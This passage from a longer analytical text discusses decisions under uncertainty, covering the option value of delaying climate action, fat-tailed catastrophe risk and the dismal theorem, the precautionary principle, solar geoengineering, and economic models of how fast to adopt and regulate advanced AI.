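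| Possible warming | Damage | Net benefit of acting now | Net benefit of waiting, if delay costs nothing | Most that delay could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C for certain | Either | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 °C or 4 °C | Linear | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 °C or 4 °C | Accelerating | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 1 °C or 5 °C | Linear | 1 | 3.5 | 71% |
| 1 °C or 5 °C | Accelerating | 5 | 8.5 | 41% |

If nobody will learn anything, only the third column matters. Uncertainty then makes no difference when damage is linear, but it raises the benefit of acting from 1 to 5 when damage accelerates. Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that uncertainty has this effect, as it did in the ozone example.

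If people will learn, the last column shows how much of the benefit of waiting could be lost through delay before waiting stops being the better choice. With linear damage, this share rises from 0% to 50% and then 71% as uncertainty grows, so Tabarrok is right that more uncertainty favours waiting. With accelerating damage, it rises to 50% and then falls to 41%, because a little uncertainty makes information worth waiting for, but a lot makes the expected harm so large that the planner can tolerate less delay. Delay is also likely to do more harm when damage accelerates, because each year's emissions make later emissions more harmful.

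Tabarrok wrote that delay is rational if knowledge about warming is growing faster than the danger. Researchers have tried to measure how quickly that knowledge is growing.

### How quickly uncertainty about warming is shrinking

The most important unknown is climate sensitivity, the amount the planet would eventually warm if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. In 1998 Ha-Duong gave the range then in use as 1.5–4.5 °C. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) gives a likely range of about 2.5–4 °C (66% chance of containing the true value) and a wider range of 2–5 °C (90% chance). The range has halved in width in almost thirty years if the old one was meant as a likely range, but has moved upwards without narrowing if the old one was meant to cover nearly all the possibilities. Either way, values below 2 °C now look improbable,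 so sensitivity is less likely to turn out low enough to justify having waited.

Some economists expect faster progress. *Deep uncertainty quantification* (Friedl, Kübler and colleagues, 2021) models a planner who updates an estimate of climate sensitivity each year from the measured temperature, but has difficulty distinguishing the effect of greenhouse gases from random weather. In this kind of model, each year adds information in proportion to the square of the warming so far, so a year at 2 °C of warming adds about 78% more than a year at 1.5 °C.

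Friedl and colleagues calculated how many years it would take, starting in 2015, to reject the possibility that sensitivity is more than 1.5 °C above the planner's current estimate:

| True climate sensitivity | Years to reach 99% confidence | Years to reach 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 °C | 5 | 9 |
| 3.4 °C | 16 | 24 |
| 4.5 °C | 27 | 39 |

Learning how sensitive the climate is takes longest when it is most sensitive, which is also when delay does the most harm. Waiting for evidence of low sensitivity works well if that evidence is coming, but people may wait decades before they can be confident that it isn't. In Pindyck's original example, waiting stopped being worthwhile if the information took more than 14 years to arrive. The comparison is only loose, because his example concerned the damage each ton of emissions does, not how much the planet warms.

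These times are probably too short, since the planner in the model already knows almost everything else about the climate. Real scientists also have to work out, for example, how quickly the oceans absorb heat. Van Wijnbergen and Willems note that this absorption can delay the full warming by as much as a century. Earlier studies that Scheidegger reviews found that learning would take decades to centuries. Research can also reveal new uncertainties, as the ozone models did in the 1970s and 1980s.

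### How much learning changes the best policy

Ha-Duong made one of the first estimates of the balance between the two irreversibilities. He compared starting strong emissions cuts at once with staying close to business as usual until 2020, when governments would choose whether to keep carbon dioxide below 450 or 550 parts per million. He assumed a 10% chance that climate damage would be 7.8 times as high as in the more likely case, a discount rate of 4%, and an energy system that took about 50 years to adjust.

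The table shows the extra cost of cutting early, as a percentage of the world's economic output in 1990. A negative figure means that cutting early was cheaper overall.

| Assumptions | If governments expect no news | If they will learn the damage by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Energy system takes 200 years to adjust | 1.24 | 0.61 |
| Energy system takes 20 years to adjust | −0.56 | −0.26 |
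| 50% chance of high damage | −10.9 | −6.05 |

In the central case, learning halved the extra cost of early cuts, because these cuts kept the lower limit achievable in case the damage proved high. The option value of early cuts was positive in six of Ha-Duong's ten cases, but it never changed which policy was better. Where early cuts were already the better choice, learning reduced their advantage. The ability to adjust later made a wrong first decision less costly in either direction, so in this model learning was a reason to worry less about that decision, more than a reason to favour either policy.

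Ha-Duong allowed only two policies, so a moderate effect could not appear as a moderate change in emissions. Friedl and colleagues let the planner choose any level of emissions each year. They used a version of DICE, a widely used model that links the economy to the climate, and measured the results partly by the social cost of carbon. This is the total future damage from one more ton of emissions, so a carbon tax should equal it.

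They found that the prospect of learning made the planner less cautious. On average, a planner who could learn allowed about 1 °C more warming by 2100 than one who could not, and set a lower carbon price. The planner who could not learn cut emissions heavily in case sensitivity was high, while the planner who could learn was able to raise the price later if necessary. In 2020, the learning planner's average price was only a third higher if the true sensitivity was 4.5 °C than if it was 2 °C, because the planner did not yet know which was true. By 2100, the price was more than twice as high at 4.5 °C as at 2 °C.

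The size of the effect is uncertain. A later summary by the Tinbergen Institute (2024) describes the fall in the carbon price as slight, but the detailed results show the price falling by about half in some cases. Scheidegger, one of the researchers, also writes that learning halves the price when sensitivity is moderate, but that it makes little difference when sensitivity is very high. The detailed results show a clear reduction at very high sensitivity too.

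A more serious limitation is that these results leave out tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly and cannot easily change back. Emitting more while still learning does little harm if the planner can always correct course, but it could do great harm if emissions cross a threshold before the planner knows where it is. The finding that learning favours higher emissions therefore comes from a model that omits the kind of irreversibility that most favours caution.

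Older studies that did include such a risk disagreed about its importance. According to Bretteville and Aaheim, Fisher and Narain (2003) assumed that higher concentrations make a catastrophe more likely and found this to be a reason to cut emissions more. Sunk investment still had the larger effect, because concentrations change little in ten years. Torvanger (1997) made a similar assumption in a three-period model and found that the irreversibility of the climate dominated. The results may differ because a longer series of decisions gives emissions more time to accumulate.

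Attitudes to risk can have as large an effect as learning. Scheidegger reports several studies in which the carbon price roughly doubled when the model separated the planner's aversion to risk from the willingness to trade present for future consumption. Friedl and colleagues found almost no effect from risk aversion, perhaps because their runs had no tipping points. Scheidegger concludes that whether uncertainty is a reason to cut emissions more depends on whether it is permanent, whether people can reduce it by learning, and whether it involves irreversible extremes.

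The type of uncertainty matters for timing too. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) extended Pindyck's model to a government that does not know whether the damage from each ton is growing or shrinking. The government waited longer on average when the damage fluctuated more from year to year, as in Pindyck's model, but acted sooner when the possible trends were further apart. Part of the reason must be that growth compounds. If damage is equally likely to grow or shrink by 2% a year, then after 50 years it will be either 2.7 times or 0.37 times today's level. The average is about 1.5 times today's level, even though the average trend is zero.

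### Cutting emissions in order to learn

Most of these models assume that information arrives whatever people do. Van Wijnbergen and Willems argue that even a sceptic who is unsure whether people are causing global warming should want to cut emissions, because doing so would help to settle the question.

Suppose that the planet warms by A degrees a decade if the cause is natural, and by B × c degrees if the cause is emissions, where c is the amount emitted. Random variation adds or subtracts up to e degrees, with every value in that range equally likely. The chance that a decade of measurements will reveal the cause is then

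P = |A − Bc| / 2e,

up to a maximum of 1. If current emissions would produce exactly the warming that a natural cause would, P is zero and nobody learns anything. To learn, people have to change what they emit. For example, suppose that A is 0.2 °C, current emissions would also cause 0.2 °C, and random variation is up to 0.2 °C either way. Cutting emissions by half gives a 25% chance of learning the cause within the decade, and stopping them altogether gives a 50% chance.

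Increasing emissions by half would also give a 25% chance of learning whether emissions are harmful. But if they were, the extra gas would already be in the air. If people instead cut emissions and found that they were harmless, they could burn the fuel later. Dependent learning was a possible reason to build part of a dam, but here it is a reason for protective action, because cutting emissions leaves people free to use what they learn.

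Van Wijnbergen and Willems point to acid rain as a precedent. In the 1960s, people argued about whether pollution was making Norwegian lakes acidic. Governments cut sulphur emissions sharply before this was settled. Several years later the lakes became less acidic, which left little doubt about the cause.

The argument is weaker for climate policy today. By 2012, most climatologists already agreed that people were the main cause of the warming, and the important question now is how sensitive the climate is. Higher emissions help answer that question because they make the warming easier to distinguish from the weather. Friedl and colleagues say this is why their planner emits more. But the gain in knowledge may be small. Ha-Duong calculated that even the most extreme cuts proposed in the 1990s would have lowered the concentration of carbon dioxide in 2020 by only 12 parts per million, when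 people had already added about 120. Friedl and colleagues' planner may also emit more just because it can correct course later, as in the two-period example above. Faster learning therefore seems a weak reason either to raise emissions or to cut them.

Van Wijnbergen and Willems also leave out sunk costs, which are the main reason to wait. They respond that governments can choose measures with lower sunk costs. A plant that captures carbon dioxide would be useless if the gas proved harmless, but a wind farm would still produce electricity. They also favour a temporary carbon tax, an idea they take from Kolstad, because a government can repeal a tax and companies can respond without buying equipment they might regret. In Pindyck's example, acting now became the better choice once about 75% of the cost was recoverable, so measures like these could change the decision. But companies that expect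 a tax to end will put off replacing their power stations and factories, so a policy that is easy to reverse may cut emissions less.

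## Climate catastrophe: when the probabilities cannot be trusted

The calculations in the previous section assigned a probability to each level of climate damage. Scientists can defend these probabilities reasonably well for 2 °C of warming but hardly at all for 10 °C, which is far outside human experience. Yet extreme warming may account for most of the expected harm, in which case the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends mainly on the least reliable probabilities.

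### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution covers its most extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, such as a bell curve's, probabilities shrink at least exponentially as outcomes become more extreme. In a fat tail, they shrink more slowly. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for warming by the end of the century. The chance of at least T degrees is e^(−T/2) in the first and (1 + T)^(−4/3) in the second.

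| Warming of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 37% | 23% |
| 4.5 °C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6 °C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10 °C | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| 20 °C | 0.005% | 1.7% |

The two distributions give almost the same probability at 4.5 °C, but the fat-tailed probability is six times as high at 10 °C and nearly 400 times as high at 20 °C. Pindyck knows of no data that could show which kind of distribution is right.

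### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that learning from limited data produces a fat-tailed probability distribution, which can make the expected loss infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem.

The argument begins with people having to learn how much growth in their consumption varies. Suppose that this growth follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. If everyone knew that s was 1, the probability of growth more than 5 below average would be about 1 in 3.5 million. Now suppose that s is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Its average is still 1, but the probability of such a bad result rises to about 1 in 4,700, almost all of it from the possibility that s is 1.5.

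In Weitzman's model, the spread of the bell curve, s, can have any value, and people estimate it from past observations. More observations make large values of s less probable, but never improbable enough to make the tail thin, because extreme events are too rare for a limited record to show how often they happen. The bell curve becomes a Student's t-distribution, which has a fat tail for any finite number of observations.

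The rest of the argument concerns how much people value extra consumption when they have very little. Economists often assume that an extra unit is worth C^(−η) to someone whose consumption is C, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable to them. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra unit rises without limit.

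Pindyck shows how the two parts combine in a simple model where T degrees of warming reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. With η at 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth (1 + T)² times as much as it would be without warming. Each time 1 + T doubles, that value quadruples, while the fat-tailed chance of warming that severe falls only by a factor of 2.5. Each doubling therefore adds about 1.6 times as much to the expected value as the one before, so the expected value is infinite. With the thin tail, the probabilities eventually fall much faster than the value rises, and the expected value is 13, compared with 1 without warming.

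Weitzman concluded that a cost-benefit analysis that ignores the tail could be badly wrong, and that economists who ignore it should have to explain why it does not matter. He did not recommend that society give up nearly all of its income to limit warming, although an infinite total, taken literally, implies that it should.

### Is the expected loss really infinite?

William Nordhaus, who created the DICE model, objected that the dismal theorem holds only under special conditions. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he agreed that the choice of distribution matters but concluded that the theorem does not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. One of the theorem's conditions is that zero consumption is infinitely bad. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), Nordhaus gives the example of a killer asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion.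 Under the theorem's assumptions, they should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny chances of disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive, which seems reasonable.

Pindyck makes a similar objection and works out what happens if the value of an extra unit stops rising at some level of warming. The following table applies his formulas to several limits:

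| Warming at which the value stops rising | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 °C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20 °C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100 °C | 13.0 | 63 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

Any limit on warming removes the infinity. With a limit of 5 °C, the thin tail even gives the stronger case for cutting emissions, because it puts twice as much probability on warming of between 2 °C and 4.5 °C as the fat tail does. Whether the tail is fat or thin therefore does not determine how much to spend.

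Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, replied that infinity was a side issue. Economists can easily remove it, but their answer then depends on how they do so. The last column of the table supports this reply, since nobody has a good reason to prefer a limit of 10 °C to one of 20 °C.

Weitzman's earlier paper has a starker example, in which climate change has a 0.5% chance of ending civilisation, and civilisation is worth V times a year's consumption to each person. With η at 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove the danger is 0.005V/(1 + 0.005V). If V is 100, roughly the value that people's choices imply they place on their own lives, the share is 33%. Weitzman uses 1,000, which gives 83%, and 10,000 would give 98%. By contrast, Pindyck (2012), in *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy*, fitted thin-tailed distributions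 to published studies and generally found that limiting warming was worth less than 2% of consumption.

Part of this gap comes from assumptions about how much damage extreme warming would do. In DICE, 10 °C of warming reduces world output by 19%. Weitzman points out that a loss of this size two centuries from now would be equivalent to slowing economic growth from 2% a year to 1.9%. He also cites research finding that with 11–12 °C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat would kill a person in about six hours. The DICE figure looks far too low, although Nordhaus never meant the formula to apply to such high temperatures.

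### How fat is the tail?

Weitzman estimated from 22 studies that climate sensitivity had about a 5% chance of exceeding 7 °C. After adding a rough allowance for greenhouse gases released by thawing soils, he put the chance of more than 10 °C at 5%. Nordhaus objected that averaging the extremes of separate studies exaggerates the tail, because combining studies based on different data should narrow the range. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that the studies were more like rival models than repeated measurements, and that even a 2% chance would be disturbing.

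Later research favours Nordhaus's numbers. The newer range in the previous section, 2–5 °C with 90% confidence, leaves only about a 10% probability of a value outside it. But the range does not show how quickly the probabilities fall above 5 °C.

Nordhaus also used evidence from ancient ice to argue that climate sensitivity is very unlikely to be above about 12 °C, which would cut off the tail of the probability distribution. Weitzman replies that an upper bound on temperature does not limit the harm. If 12 °C of warming could destroy civilisation, the calculation still depends on the value placed on civilisation.

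Nordhaus studied economic collapses using ten-year falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In his formula, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if risk aversion is above 1 + k, where a lower k means a fatter tail. He estimated k at about 4.2 for all large falls and 2.4 for the very worst, so risk aversion would have to be above 3.4 even on the lower estimate. Pindyck gives the usual range as 1.5 to 4, which makes an infinite result unlikely but not impossible. The comparison with national collapses is also too reassuring, because a collapsing world would have no neighbours to provide aid and trade.

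### What the theorem leaves out

The dismal theorem does not include any policies. As Nordhaus points out, if no measure can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect which measure we choose. A large expected loss is a reason to spend money only if the spending would reduce that loss.

Stand Up Economist's *Climate change fat tails my paper with Gerard Roe* notes that the oceans warm very slowly and that very high climate sensitivity takes a long time to have its full effect. People might therefore have centuries to respond before warming reached 10 °C. But Weitzman cites estimates that about 70% of the added carbon dioxide would still be in the air a hundred years after all emissions stopped. If the concentration peaked at 800 parts per million, it would be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years. So people might see the disaster coming long before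 it arrived and still be unable to prevent it by cutting emissions.

Pindyck's other objection is that climate change is not the only possible catastrophe. If there were twelve, and preventing each seemed worth 10% of the world's income on its own, preventing them all would take 120%, so the amount worth spending on each must fall. Other dangers also have a smaller effect in the opposite direction, because they make the future poorer and further losses more painful. Weitzman accepts that other dangers may need their own analysis, but denies that this is a reason to ignore climate change. Both are right, so we cannot decide how much to spend on one catastrophe without looking at the others.

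Weitzman thinks that someone who finds the fat-tailed and thin-tailed views equally credible should lean towards the fat-tailed one, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. In the table above, this is good advice if losses keep growing up to 20 °C, but bad advice if they stop growing at 5 °C. Pindyck agrees that a significant chance of catastrophe can justify strong action, and adds that this does not require a fat tail. Neither resolves how much to spend when nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is. The precautionary principle is an attempt to answer this without a full set of probabilities.

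### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under Principle 15, when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

This is a weak version. It rules out one excuse for delay, as the argument for acting in the first section does, but it doesn't determine which measures are worth their cost. Few people object to it, but a government in 1992 could not have used it to decide how far to cut emissions.

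Strong versions of the precautionary principle require precaution or forbid the dangerous activity. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature says that activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature should not go ahead if their potential harm is not fully understood. Other versions require whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power because of the risk of accidents may burn more coal instead, which also kills people. The principle then forbids both nuclear power and the ban. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks, such as those of a new technology, and overlook others.

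Defenders have replied by restricting the principle. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), accepts choosing the option with the least bad worst case only under four conditions, three of which come from John Rawls:

1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome the cautious option guarantees.
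3. The other options could have unacceptable results.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Gardiner thinks climate change plausibly meets these conditions. The second is the most doubtful, because cheap energy can bring very large gains to people in poor countries. The fourth reintroduces probability, since calling an outcome realistic means roughly judging it likely enough to matter. This seems unavoidable, because without such a condition, anyone applying the principle would have to take every imaginable disaster seriously, including the asteroid with a chance of 1 in 10^1,000,000.

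In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel requires precautions to be proportionate, which means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule used to justify it does not also forbid it. Among consistent precautions, decision-makers should prefer the less costly, which is the efficiency requirement. Suppose the rule is to prevent any catastrophe for which scientists know a plausible mechanism. A gradually rising carbon tax is consistent with this rule if there is no plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe, but a sudden worldwide ban on fossil fuels is not, because it could cause famine. The consistency requirement largely answers Sunstein's charge, but only where at least one available measure is free of catastrophic risk.

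### Using probabilities that are only partly reliable

Under Gardiner's first condition, probabilities are either reliable or not, but many cases are in between. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty and Policy*, places ambiguity between risk and ignorance (a complete lack of relevant evidence).

A single decision can involve more than one level of uncertainty. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Making Climate Decisions*, suggest that scientists may be able to give fairly good probabilities for the average global temperature, but not for food production at that temperature, which also depends on regional weather and how well institutions cope. For the less certain outcomes, they discuss using a set of probabilities instead of a single figure.

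A range is often enough to make a decision. Suppose experts will say only that the chance of a catastrophe is between 0.5% and 10%. A measure with an action threshold of 0.2% is worth taking wherever the true probability lies in that range, and a measure with a threshold of 20% is not. The experts' disagreement matters only for measures with thresholds inside the range. Cheap precautions against climate change can therefore be justified without settling how likely extreme outcomes are, while the most expensive ones cannot.

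### Do worse models strengthen the case for precaution?

Norman and colleagues, whose question about a world without reliable models came up in the first section, go further. They argue that governments should cut emissions "regardless of what climate-models tell us":

1. Emissions are changing the atmosphere on a scale large enough to matter.
2. In complex systems, harm rises faster than the size of the disturbance.
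3. There is only one planet, so nobody could correct a mistake on that scale.
4. The less people understand the system, the less able they are to rule out such a mistake.

Therefore, anyone who thinks large emissions are safe has to prove it, and worse models make the proof harder.

This is a good reply to someone who concludes that emissions are safe because the models are unreliable. But the argument is less independent of models than it looks, because its first two premises are claims about how the climate works. If people knew nothing about the climate, they would have no reason to think that more carbon dioxide was worse than less. The argument rests on confidence in basic physics, combined with doubt about the details.

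The argument also depends on the unstated premise that emitting greenhouse gases is the intervention and cutting them is not. Someone who thinks the economy is the poorly understood system can use the same reasoning to argue against large emissions cuts (see the first section).

The premise is still defensible for emissions, because there are reasons to treat the two systems differently. Weitzman notes that carbon dioxide stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years before industry, and had passed 390 by 2011. Economies have changed their main fuels several times, though never as fast as some climate targets require. A government can also slow or reverse emissions cuts that cause hardship, but it cannot quickly remove carbon dioxide from the air. These facts favour caution about emissions, and also cutting them at a pace economies have some experience of. Comparing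 how far each option goes beyond past experience, and how easily people could reverse it, is more useful than arguing over which one counts as the intervention.

Norman and colleagues also write that even a very low probability is unacceptable when a risk affects everyone. Without a lower limit on the probability, this rule has the same problem as the asteroid example. It would also forbid any remedy that carried a tiny risk to the whole planet.

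### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering, another proposed remedy, does carry such a risk. The most studied form would use aircraft to release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would turn into tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Volcanoes do the same thing, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about 0.5 °C for a year or two.

The droplets fall out of the air within about two years, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Solar geoengineering is therefore easy to reverse at first but dangerous to reverse later. Suppose it offset 0.2 °C of warming a decade for fifty years, or 1 °C in total. If a war or an economic collapse then grounded the aircraft, most of that warming could arrive within ten or twenty years, at 0.5–1 °C a decade. Ecosystems and farmers would have to adapt several times faster than if nobody had used geoengineering.

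People cite ignorance both for and against geoengineering. Weitzman thought in 2009 that nobody could rule out runaway warming, and that geoengineering looked like a cheap and quick way to reduce the danger in an emergency. He wanted much more research and experimentation, but warned that the side effects were largely unknown. A Center for Global Development commentary on his argument stressed that scientists had little idea how spraying sulphur might affect winds, clouds and rainfall.

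In 2013, Jim Haywood and colleagues found that large volcanic eruptions in the northern hemisphere had preceded three of the four driest summers in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, between 1900 and 2010. Their simulations suggested that spraying only in the northern hemisphere could cause similar droughts. Spraying both hemispheres evenly should reduce this problem, but it requires countries to cooperate.

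For geoengineering, the argument from bad models gives opposite answers depending on the baseline. If the baseline is today's atmosphere, geoengineering is a planetary intervention that nobody has proved safe. Against the preindustrial atmosphere, it may look like a partial repair, and the possibility of extreme warming may look like a reason to use it. Physical facts helped to decide which baseline was better for emissions, but they help less here because the climate would move outside past experience with or without geoengineering. Geoengineering would add sulphur without removing the extra carbon dioxide, so it would not restore the preindustrial atmosphere.

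A comparison of the probabilities makes the disagreement clearer. Let p be the chance of a climate disaster without geoengineering, r the chance that warming would still cause one with it, and q the chance that geoengineering itself would cause one. If the disasters are equally bad and rarely happen together, geoengineering reduces the danger only if

p − r > q.

If geoengineering would reduce the chance of a warming disaster, p, from 5% to 1%, it helps only if its own risk, q, is below 4%. Supporters who cite ignorance about warming are saying that p might be large, and opponents who cite ignorance about side effects are saying that q might be. Neither argument is enough without an estimate of the other risk. The plausible ranges currently overlap, so the formula doesn't clearly show whether geoengineering would help. If measurements showed that p was 40% and geoengineering could lower it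 to 10%, the limit on q would rise to 30%, and the case for using it would be much stronger.

It is therefore reasonable not to use solar geoengineering now and to find out more about it. Most public positions are compatible with this, though they differ over research. In 2022, scholars led by the political scientist Frank Biermann called for an international agreement not to use the technology, and for bans on outdoor experiments and on public funding to develop it. In 2023, more than 60 scientists, including the climatologist James Hansen, called for more research without endorsing its use. In early 2024, the UN Environment Assembly failed to agree on a Swiss proposal for an expert group to study the technology. That December, the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on using solar geoengineering, with regular reviews of the evidence. In 2025, the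 UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million of research, including small outdoor experiments.

Research is like making the swine flu vaccine in 1976 without injecting it, since it keeps an option open at a fairly low cost. Opponents worry that governments will cut emissions less if they expect a technical fix, and that a funded programme will be hard to stop. The first worry is serious, because less effort on emissions would raise p. But without research, a government facing an emergency might use the technology anyway, knowing even less about it.

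Unlike the vaccine, spraying also cannot be fully tested before large-scale use. Small experiments can show how the droplets form and how long they last, but not what years of spraying would do to the monsoons. Even after large-scale use began, scientists might need many years to separate its effects from ordinary variation in the weather.

### When every option could end in disaster

The worst-case rule works well when at least one option avoids disaster without unbearable sacrifice. Gardiner's conditions describe roughly this situation, and steadily reducing emissions comes close to it when the alternative is unlimited growth in emissions. For solar geoengineering, both using it and refusing to use it could end in an irreversible disaster, so the rule can only be used to judge which disaster would be worse.

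The worst-case rule can lead to very bad advice. Suppose one option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 100, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of a loss of 99. Under the rule, the second option is better, although its expected loss is 99 times as high. Rejecting this advice requires probabilities, but it is enough to know roughly that the first loss is much less likely than the second. If both worst cases were human extinction, the options would tie under the rule, and even a rough ranking of their probabilities would be more useful.

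Worst-case reasoning is still useful for improving an option. The worst outcome of solar geoengineering is probably much less bad if it offsets only a little of the warming, if several countries keep aircraft ready in case one stops spraying, and if emissions fall fast enough for the spraying to end within decades. Weitzman similarly argues that people should weigh the fat tail of a proposed solution against the fat tail of the problem. Each safeguard costs money or reduces the cooling, and deciding whether it is worthwhile again requires at least a rough idea of how likely the disaster is.

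## Regulating advanced AI: when learning depends on deployment

Some effects of solar geoengineering would appear only after years of large-scale use, and the same may be true of advanced general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI), which can write, program and do many other kinds of work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Early rules may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

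In AI regulation, waiting can mean delaying either the technology or the law. Deploying AI is an intervention in a society that nobody fully understands, and restricting it is a protective action. Someone who wants to know more before taking an irreversible step could therefore favor either delay, depending on whether deployment or regulation seems harder to undo.

### What is hard to undo

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Stolen weights can't be recalled either. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that a developer who discovers a dangerous ability before release can delay the release, but the delay does not help if a foreign government already has the weights.

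People can also come to depend on a technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) suggests that schools might be unable to give up language models even after finding that they harm learning. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) uses the older example of nuclear power to show how an early choice can shut out alternatives. Heavy-water reactors were at first cheaper to run than light-water ones and probably safer. But American submarines used light-water reactors, private companies built on that work, and the other designs fell behind.

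Rules are hard to undo for political reasons. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock note that updating the $100 million threshold would have required a new bill, and that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

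Delay may also cause permanent losses. Winter and Bullock blame barriers to nuclear power for hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. If AI would speed up medical research, a later change of policy would not help patients who died during the delay.

### When learning comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman, economists at MIT, built a model of how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Its main assumptions are:

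- Every sector can use the technology, which improves faster than the old one.
- It may lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks, and nobody knows beforehand whether it will.
- After a disaster, some sectors cannot go back to the old technology and continue to suffer damage greater than the benefit.
- The damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities.
- People learn as time passes, however much or little they use the technology. Each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming.

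A sector should adopt the technology when the extra output it would get now is greater than

μ × λ × η × K.

Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector would be stuck with the technology, and K is the present value of what it would then lose. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is 50%. A sector that adopts at once therefore has about a 0.5% chance per year of getting stuck with a harmful technology.

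As the years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology pulls further ahead of the old one. The sectors with the least potential damage adopt first. The table applies the formula to the two growth rates that Acemoglu and Lensman use for the new technology, with the old technology growing by 2% a year.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Best share of sectors using it, 2.6% growth | Best share of sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
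|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should start slowly and then speed up. More surprisingly, the economy should take longer to fully adopt a technology that grows faster, mainly because the damage grows along with the technology. At the paper's discount rate of 4%, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 71 times its first-year amount, compared with 500 times if it grows by 3.8% a year. Faster growth also means that most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them.

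This result is sensitive to the discount rate. At 5%, with everything else unchanged, the economy should fully adopt the faster-growing technology after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36. The order reverses because the discount rate is now further from 3.8%. The case for gradual adoption is more robust, since it requires only a serious chance of getting stuck and a reasonable prospect of learning.

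Companies left alone would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman consider a tax to correct this. Suppose a disaster would do damage worth three times a sector's output, and a third of it would fall on outsiders. In the slower-growth example, the tax would start at about 36% of the sector's output and decline as confidence grew. A government that cannot set a separate tax for each sector could instead ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date and let companies in the other sectors decide whether to adopt it.

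### When learning comes from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans disputes the assumption that people can learn as much about a technology without using it. Learning without use, which he calls "lab learning", suits a drug or a building material better than a technology whose effects depend on how people respond to it. A social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once millions of people use it. A trial can also make a technology look worse than it is. Students might lose motivation when AI first disrupts their exams, but learn more in the long run with a personal AI tutor.

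Gans's model has two periods. Using AI fully brings a benefit of b in each period, but does damage of d if AI is harmful, where d is greater than b. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period depends on how much people use AI. At 30% of full use, for example, the chance is 30%.

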